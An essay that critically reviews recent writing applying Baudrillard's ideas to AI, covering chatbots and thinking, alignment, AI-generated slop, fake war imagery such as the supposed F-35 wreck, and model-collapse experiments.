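Baudrillard's biographers Nicol and Fantin are more interested in what AI does to thinking. The Week published their essay in November 2025 as *Jean Baudrillard philosopher who predicted artificial intelligence thirty years before ChatGPT*. Taken literally, the headline is wrong, because researchers had used the term "artificial intelligence" since the 1950s. At most, he predicted how people would behave around such machines.

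Nicol and Fantin quote fairly general passages from Baudrillard. In 1986 he wrote that a screen and a network had replaced the scene and the mirror, and he pictured each person alone at the controls of a machine, like "an astronaut in a bubble". Nicol and Fantin infer the smartphone from this, but the image fits a person at a home computer just as well, and arguably better, since people also carry phones when they are with others. They also connect his "spectacle of thought" with people who now treat ChatGPT as an oracle or fall in love with a chatbot. These are reasonable applications, but Baudrillard described neither. Their explanation for the odd behaviour of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, that it has access to posts on the social network X, does not draw on Baudrillard.

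They allow that Baudrillard may be wrong in predicting that machines will never take pleasure in what they do. They cite Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress whose introductory Facebook post declared that she felt real emotions, but a publicity post for an invented character is very weak evidence of feeling.

Baudrillard's phrase about AI letting people put off thinking forever doesn't distinguish giving up thought from thinking about something else. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel suggest that people who use ChatGPT for a first draft stop thinking as they write and instead think about what to ask for, generating several versions of a text. That is still thinking, though it may be a poorer way to do it, particularly for someone who has not yet learned to write.

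### Alignment as a perfect crime

In *AI's Perfect Crime*, Debrix expects alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human goals and values, to backfire. He starts from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI may escape human control, and from a 2024 report, commissioned by the US State Department, that described an "extinction-level" threat. Alignment is one response to such dangers. Debrix describes it as inserting moral rules into algorithms and compares it to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. In his view, people apply moral rules flexibly and according to context, but a machine that perfected those rules might apply them without that flexibility, and people would then lose some of their capacity to act as moral agents.

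Debrix sees alignment as a symptom of the perfect crime, the project of verifying everything and, people hoped, remaking the world in the image of human reason. He quotes *Impossible Exchange* (1999), in which Baudrillard calls AI "the final solution to thinking". Debrix interprets fears of extinction as a form of mourning. In his view, the independent human subject has been disappearing for decades, and people who warn of a future catastrophe are grieving for that largely vanished subject. He ends with a Ted Chiang story in which humans survive alongside far cleverer "metahumans" and spend their time interpreting research they cannot follow.

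This has some force as an account of why people want AI, but it has much less to offer on alignment as a technical problem. Debrix relies on press reports, and his picture of moral rules inside an algorithm is misleading. Developers mostly train a model on examples and on ratings of its answers, then try to find out how it behaves in situations the training did not cover. He comes closest to this difficulty when he quotes the journalist Matthew Hutson, who warns that an AI may grant a wish exactly as stated and still not give people what they wanted. That can happen because people cannot fully state what they want and nobody can check every situation in advance. Alignment researchers would welcome the total verification that Debrix fears. Janus is almost as speculative, but at least asks which characters a model should simulate and how people could specify and control them.

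Debrix's account also fits any outcome. If alignment succeeds, the project of verification is complete, and if it fails, humanity has brought about its own disappearance as planned. No experiment could count against the account, so it gives an engineer no reason to prefer one method to another. His worry about moral judgment is more useful because someone could test whether people who regularly take moral advice from a chatbot become worse at judging cases without it. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel cite a starting point, the work of Krügel and colleagues on ChatGPT's influence on users' moral judgments.

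Debrix also disputes the philosopher Byung-Chul Han's claim in *Non-things* (2022) that AI computes but cannot think. Han borrows from Martin Heidegger the idea that thinking begins when the world grips a person, before any reflection. In Han's view, a machine has no world to grip it, so it can only process facts it already has. Debrix replies that ChatGPT writes poems and term papers that did not exist before and adjusts them to the setting, and he cites Hinton's opinion that the most advanced systems understand. He is right that this is more than processing fixed facts, but Han's argument is about what thinking is, and examples of what ChatGPT can produce don't answer it. Debrix himself admits that probably nobody can settle whether the "passion" in such work is real or simulated.

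This reply is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Debrix's essay. Baudrillard thought that intelligent machines offered only a spectacle of thought, which puts him closer to Han than to Hinton. Debrix partly recognizes this when he notes that Han, too, fears human thinking will become mechanical. But if ChatGPT does think, as Debrix suggests against Han, then AI has not put an end to thinking, and what Baudrillard called the perfect crime is incomplete.

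## AI slop and the hyperreal internet

Writers on AI slop argue that generated pictures, videos and texts now fill so much of the internet that people judge real things by them. If they are right, someone could spot every fake and still live in hyperreality. This broader claim fits Baudrillard better than the argument about deepfakes does, because he was writing about whole societies. It is also harder to test, and most of its proponents rely on examples.

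### Four uses of "hyperreal"

Kperogi's newspaper column draws on everyday observations. Surgeons reshape women's bodies to match curves that celebrities and edited images made popular, and natural bodies then seem inadequate. An unedited photograph looks raw beside a filtered one. People who spent years learning to write well are now suspected of using a chatbot. Baudrillard helps explain these cases because the image comes first and people judge real bodies and sentences against it. Kperogi gives no figures on how common this is, but a researcher could study it.

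Elsewhere in the column, Kperogi borrows only a word from Baudrillard. His father-in-law, who is over eighty, excitedly shared videos of Donald Trump and of Burkina Faso's leader Ibrahim Traoré until Kperogi told him they were AI-generated. This is an ordinary case of someone being deceived and then corrected. Kperogi also writes that the question "Is it real?" has lost its meaning, but his column begins with men who ask it by reflex, and people seem, if anything, to ask it more than they used to.

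Myers and Story (2026), in *The Sloppy Hyperreality of Sora*, discuss the app OpenAI built around its video generator, where every clip is AI-generated. They note that OpenAI advertised "hyperreal motion and sound", by which it presumably meant that the videos look lifelike. Their best example of hyperreality in Baudrillard's sense involves no AI. Tourists in Rome look for cafés that resemble the ones in Hollywood films, and these expectations affect what people build. Myers and Story wonder what Rome will look like once children raised on "Italian brainrot", a genre of absurd AI-generated memes, begin to travel. Refitting a real café to match a meme would be a clear case of precession.

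They also make two opposite predictions. Sora may draw people further into hyperreality, or it may seem so artificial that some viewers begin to distrust all media and look for experience elsewhere. Baudrillard thought Disneyland's open fakery made Los Angeles look real by comparison, but under the second prediction, Sora's open fakery makes other media look fake too. His theory doesn't establish which effect is stronger, and the essay has no evidence about viewers that might settle the question. McKenzie mentions in his 2026 essay *Enter the Sloptrix* that OpenAI had suddenly rolled Sora back, though he adds that slop doesn't depend on any one platform.

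Westbrook (2026), an education researcher at Auckland University of Technology, is more hopeful in *AI Slop's carnival of (im)possibilities*. She uses "hyperreal" to mean realistic-looking and doesn't cite Baudrillard. She takes her theory from Mikhail Bakhtin, who described carnival as a time when people mock official truths and turn the usual order upside down. In this sense, a realistic picture of something impossible, such as a dog driving a getaway car in a 2024 music video, mocks the habit of treating photographs as proof. Westbrook thinks such pictures could teach the public what scholars have long said, that people construct every image. Victorian photographers, for example, painted on negatives to slim their sitters' waists.

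Still, those waists belonged to women who had posed for the camera. Westbrook's own counterexample is a picture of a crying child holding a wet puppy. In 2024, millions of people saw the child as a victim of Hurricane Helene, and Republicans used the picture as proof that the Biden administration had failed. Nothing in it was absurd, so viewers had no hint that they should doubt it. Westbrook accepts that slop can do this kind of harm. She selected the images in her article and reworked several with ChatGPT, so they illustrate how people might read slop but aren't evidence of how people actually read it.

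Konzack (2025), in *Generative AI, Simulacra, and the Transformation of Media Production*, interprets six productions. He chose them partly because they clearly illustrate Baudrillard's theory, so their agreement with it is not much of a test. One is *Nothing, Forever*, an animated sitcom modelled on *Seinfeld* that began streaming on Twitch in December 2022. Language models, including GPT-3, wrote its dialogue as it went along. Konzack puts it in the fourth phase of the image because he thinks it refers to nothing outside itself. But it draws on *Seinfeld*, and in February 2023 Twitch suspended it after its comedian character, Larry Feinberg, made homophobic and transphobic remarks. Nobody had intended the remarks, but they were offensive because they were about real groups of people.

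Two of the advertisements Konzack discusses are more useful. In 2024 Coca-Cola used AI to remake its 1995 Christmas commercial, and critics found the result soulless. They could evidently tell the copy from the original, and preferred the original. For a 2022 campaign, Nike used archive footage to model how Serena Williams played in 1999 and 2017, then simulated 130,000 games between the two versions. Baudrillard's concept of simulation describes this well, since a model produced games that nobody had played, but the games are interesting only because the model is based on a real player.

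### The F-35 that nobody shot down

Soon after Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, Iranian state media claimed that air defences had shot down two Israeli F-35 fighter jets, which would have been the first such loss anywhere. A picture of the supposed wreckage was circulating by 14 June. Crawford (2025), in *Eating the Future*, says it showed a glowing engine and oddly green, untouched grass, though she calls the jet American. Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation based in Canada, found the same faults in a photo that state television aired widely. Factnameh's *The First AI War* adds that the Star of David was in the wrong place and the scale was unrealistic.

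State television withdrew the claim on 10 July, but called it a "Zionist psychological operation". Months later the head of the state broadcaster, Peyman Jabali, admitted a professional blunder. According to EurAsian Times' *No F-35 Shot Down*, he said a military official had supplied the report, and he asked, "Were we in the sky to witness the fighter jet crash?" The image belongs to Baudrillard's third phase, because it hid the absence of any wreck.

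Commentators often connect such pictures with Baudrillard's *The Gulf War did not take place* (1991), which grew out of three newspaper essays published before, during and after the American-led war against Iraq. As Australian Book Review explains, he meant that the suffering of those who died was missing from the war that distant audiences consumed. He did not deny the deaths. He also thought "war" was the wrong word for bombing that met so little resistance. The book describes pilots who have run out of targets and Iraqis who have run out of decoys, so that "the same target must be bombed five times". Perhaps 25,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died, compared with fewer than 300 coalition troops, but Western viewers mostly saw precise strikes.

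Much of the 1991 Gulf War footage was genuine but misled people through what it left out, whereas the 2025 F-35 image was false and showed an event that had not happened. Calling the F-35 image false is an adequate correction, but nobody could have corrected the Gulf War coverage that way. Baudrillard's argument therefore adds a question about true pictures that fact-checkers don't usually ask.

The EurAsian Times article shows why the question matters. After dismissing the wreck as fake, it praises the real aircraft. The chief executive of Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, describes the company's planes as operating "essentially undetected", and an American commander says the operation validated everything his side had been saying about the jet. These statements may all be accurate, but they present a clean war of superior machines and leave out the people on the ground, much as television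 coverage of the Gulf War did in 1991.

Paul Patton, who translated the essays, argues that using the media to feed disinformation to an enemy belongs to the "logic of simulation" (quoted in *July 15th*, a page of UNC Charlotte course notes). His view would bring fake images under the same theory. This makes the theory broader but less useful, because genuine footage, decoys and forgeries all become examples of the same thing. Strehle (2014) reads the essays as a "poetic anthropology of war" that creates the object it describes. That reading would protect Baudrillard from factual objections, but then nobody could use the essays as evidence about a particular war.

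The newsletter The Ruffian objects that the 1991 war had obvious economic and geopolitical causes, so there is no need to explain it through television. It finds the argument more persuasive for the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026. During that war, in April 2026, American forces rescued the crew of an F-15E that had gone down in Iran, and social media users shared AI-generated photos of one of the airmen, which PolitiFact rated false. This case contrasts with that of the F-35 because the event was real and only the photos were fake.

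*The Simulation of Modern Conflicts* (2024) tries to distinguish hyperreality from misinformation, which is false but not meant to harm, and disinformation, which people spread knowing it is false. Of the 108 articles it reviewed on Ukraine or on Israel and Palestine, 13 were relevant, and these generally used Baudrillard as a supporting reference. But the paper defines hyperreality as people's interactions with "fake simulations of reality", so its definition still depends on falsehood. Baudrillard's Gulf War essays suggest a better distinction, since a broadcast can be hyperreal without containing anything false.

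The strongest support for hyperreality in the 2025 war comes from real images that people refused to believe. Factnameh describes an authentic video of a missile strike on a busy Tehran street, with cars flying into the air, which many viewers dismissed as AI-generated. Five days into the 2026 war, EBU's *AI on the frontlines* similarly reported that false material was passing as real and real images were being flagged as false. Fact-checkers could still establish that the Tehran video was genuine, so the distinction between real and fake had not disappeared, even though viewers had lost confidence in it.

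### Whether generated content feeds on itself

Estimates of how much of the internet is AI-generated depend on what is counted. In October 2025, the search-marketing firm Graphite reported the results of running an automated detector on a sample of 65,000 English-language articles published since 2020. It classed about half of the newest articles as mainly AI-written, a share that had stopped rising. Graphite also found that people had written most of the articles that ranked in Google's results. In late 2025, the video-software company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and judged that 104 of the first 500 short videos it received were AI-generated.

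These estimates are rough, because detectors make mistakes and a new account has no viewing history to guide what it is shown. But they are better evidence than the totals that usually appear in essays on slop. McKenzie mentions 700 million images made in a single week of 2025, during a craze for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. BGR's *Israel-Iran Conflict Sees Massive Surge In Fake, AI-Generated Content* cites a BBC finding that three AI videos about the 2025 war drew more than 100 million views. These totals don't measure what share of people's viewing is AI-generated. None of these figures support the Dead Internet Theory, mentioned by Myers and Story, which holds that bots and slop have taken over most of the internet.

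Slop is said to feed on itself because companies train models on text and pictures from the web, including what earlier models produced. El Moussaoui (2025), in *Future Illiteracies*, sees this happening in architecture, where AI designs serve as the basis for further AI designs, and calls the result hyperreal. His example is an image model trained only on "Bionic Futuristic" interiors, which produces more of them whatever the user asks for. But someone chose that narrow collection, so the example is about a lack of variety in the data. He doesn't measure whether designs drift further from real buildings with each round of training.

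In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested this loop in an experiment published in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on text from its predecessor and repeated this for several generations. Rare content disappeared from the output first. After nine generations, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues had compared the process to mad cow disease in an earlier study. Crawford relies on both studies when she writes that AI will eat itself and collapse into noise.

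That conclusion depends heavily on discarding the original data. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the human data and added generated data in each round, and the errors stopped growing. The web is closer to this second set-up, because old pages mostly remain when new ones appear. Developers also filter what they collect, and they deliberately generate training data in subjects such as mathematics, where they can check the answers. Models continued to improve through 2025 and 2026 while slop spread. There is still a milder worry that unusual styles and rare facts become harder to find among so much average material.

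The experiments are a problem for the view that AI output consists of signs that no longer need an original. A model's output collapsed when researchers cut it off from human text, but not when they kept the human text. Baudrillard did not have training data in mind, but if the loop illustrated his theory, as some writers suggest, the output should have held up without human text.

### Too much reality, or too little

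In *Hyporeality, the Society of the Selfie and Identification Politics*, Merrin (2021) thinks "hyperreality" is out of date. He ties it to the age of broadcasting, when a few organisations used huge amounts of material to perfect one version of the world for everybody. Smartphones then let everyone produce images of their own lives. Merrin compares the outcome to economic overproduction, which lowers the value of goods. He calls this condition hyporeality, from the Greek for "under", and defines it as one where "the personal reality is hyperinflated and the real as a shared experience hyperdeflates". He argues that once reality has shrunk to the self and what it produces, it takes little or nothing to create a reality or to believe in one.

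Merrin wrote before the boom in generative AI, but his last point fits slop well. Hyperreality should be more perfect than the real thing, but the F-35 picture was crude. Factnameh found another picture, of a ridiculously proportioned jet half-buried in sand, which supporters of the Iranian government shared gleefully. Merrin's account can explain why they didn't need a better one. He also keeps an important idea from late Baudrillard, who wrote that an excess of reality stops people believing in it.

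The events of 13 June 2025, however, count against the comparison with overproduction. When the first explosions hit Tehran, Factnameh expected the usual flood of old photographs with new captions and found none. Residents had published so much genuine footage that fakes were less useful, at least on that first day. The AI images arrived within a day, after Iran had retaliated, and many showed damage in Israel that had not occurred. State television also helped to spread the F-35 story, so the episode was partly old-fashioned broadcasting to a national audience.

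### Money and unpaid work

Crawford mentions Baudrillard only briefly. She finds it hardly controversial that simulation comes before the real, but says slop "just smothers" the territory in his story of the map "in synthetic goop". Her own explanation starts from Karl Marx's argument that industrial cities broke a natural cycle in which farm waste went back into the soil. The waste instead piled up in the cities as filth, while the fields lost their nutrients. Crawford thinks generative AI similarly takes in human culture, along with electricity, water and minerals, and leaves behind slop and pollution.

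She also explains who makes slop and why. She cites reporting that Instagram pays roughly $120 per million views, and the payment is the same for a war fake as for a video of rabbits on a trampoline. Workers in poorer countries use AI to make posts for audiences in rich countries, where advertising is worth more. In *AI generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech*, Copeland found online creators earning money the same way from fakes of the 2026 war that had collected hundreds of millions of views. This explanation implies that slop would decline if platforms stopped paying for it, which is a more specific prediction than any that follows from hyperreality.

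Slop seems to fit only partly into Baudrillard's fourth, viral stage, where signs spread by contagion, without a code. McKenzie reports a similar idea from the writer Ruby Justice Thelot, who says that a slop image exists to be spread and no longer to represent anything. This describes a feed full of unrelated clips rather well, and the spread looks like contagion to a user scrolling through it. But payment per million views and the ranking system that decides who sees a clip are both rules, so the spread looks much less like contagion to the company that sets the rates.

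Crawford's account also has weaknesses. She treats the slop economy's collapse as inevitable, partly because of training experiments whose findings later work has qualified. She also cites an International Energy Agency forecast that compares AI's electricity use in 2030 with Japan's today, but the forecast covers data centres generally, and slop accounts for an unknown share of their use.

Quelhas Freire (2024) makes more use of Baudrillard in *Simulating Subjectivity*, an outline for the Association of Internet Researchers about the unpaid work behind language models. People wrote posts for one another on the discussion site Reddit, which then sold access to the posts as training data, in licences worth $203 million by early 2024. Quelhas Freire calls such recorded conversation the "digital common" and argues that language models could not exist without it.

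Quelhas Freire then turns to Baudrillard, who thought that modern systems need the public mainly to respond. People confirm that the system works by answering polls and reacting to broadcasts. Quelhas Freire calls this role the "subject function" and argues that chatbots can now perform it, because they produce replies without needing a person to respond. The theory is useful here because it explains why a company might value an automatic respondent even if nobody mistakes it for a person. The argument also connects with Baudrillard's concern for reciprocal exchange. Quelhas Freire sets out a programme but has not yet tested it on a case, such as a forum where bots have replaced most of the users.

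The idea of a "digital common" does not rely on Baudrillard, and it weakens the popular version of his argument. If language models depend on millions of conversations between real people, calling the models' output a copy without an original hides who did the work and makes it harder for those people to ask for payment.

### The value of an origin

Oleg Maltsev, the chief editor of *Baudrillard Now*, accepts in a 2026 essay that AI has automated the production of simulacra. He argues that plausibility used to depend on a witness or an author, and that AI now produces it without either. But he concludes that this makes reality more valuable. When anyone can generate a convincing photograph, people will want to know who took it, where, and whether there are other frames from the same minute. He expects archives, diaries, field recordings and, above all, expeditions to become more important,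 because nobody can generate a journey that someone has actually made. Maltsev himself runs an expeditionary research group, and he offers no figures showing that demand for such things is rising.

His conclusion is hard to reconcile with the idea that the real has vanished, because an origin can only become more valuable if some things have one and people can find out which. A strict follower of Baudrillard might answer that the new demand for documents is itself a symptom of the real's disappearance. Baudrillard wrote of a "panic-stricken production of the real", and on this view a certificate of origin for every photograph would be another step towards what he called the "perfect crime", the elimination of reality.

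This may describe the mood of the people who want certificates, but it doesn't make the certificates wrong. Fact-checkers already rely on finding out where material came from. Factnameh traced a video captioned "Doomsday in Tel Aviv", which the *Tehran Times* had posted as breaking news, to a TikTok account that regularly publishes imaginary destruction. It also found that a supposed missile crater in Israel came from an art account and was older than the war. The Quint's *AI-Generated Video Falsely Shared as One of Iran Downing American F-35 Jet* identified a later fake through a hidden watermark that Google's tools had left in the sound and picture. The *Tehran Times* left its video online even after Factnameh had debunked it and other users had attached a correction.
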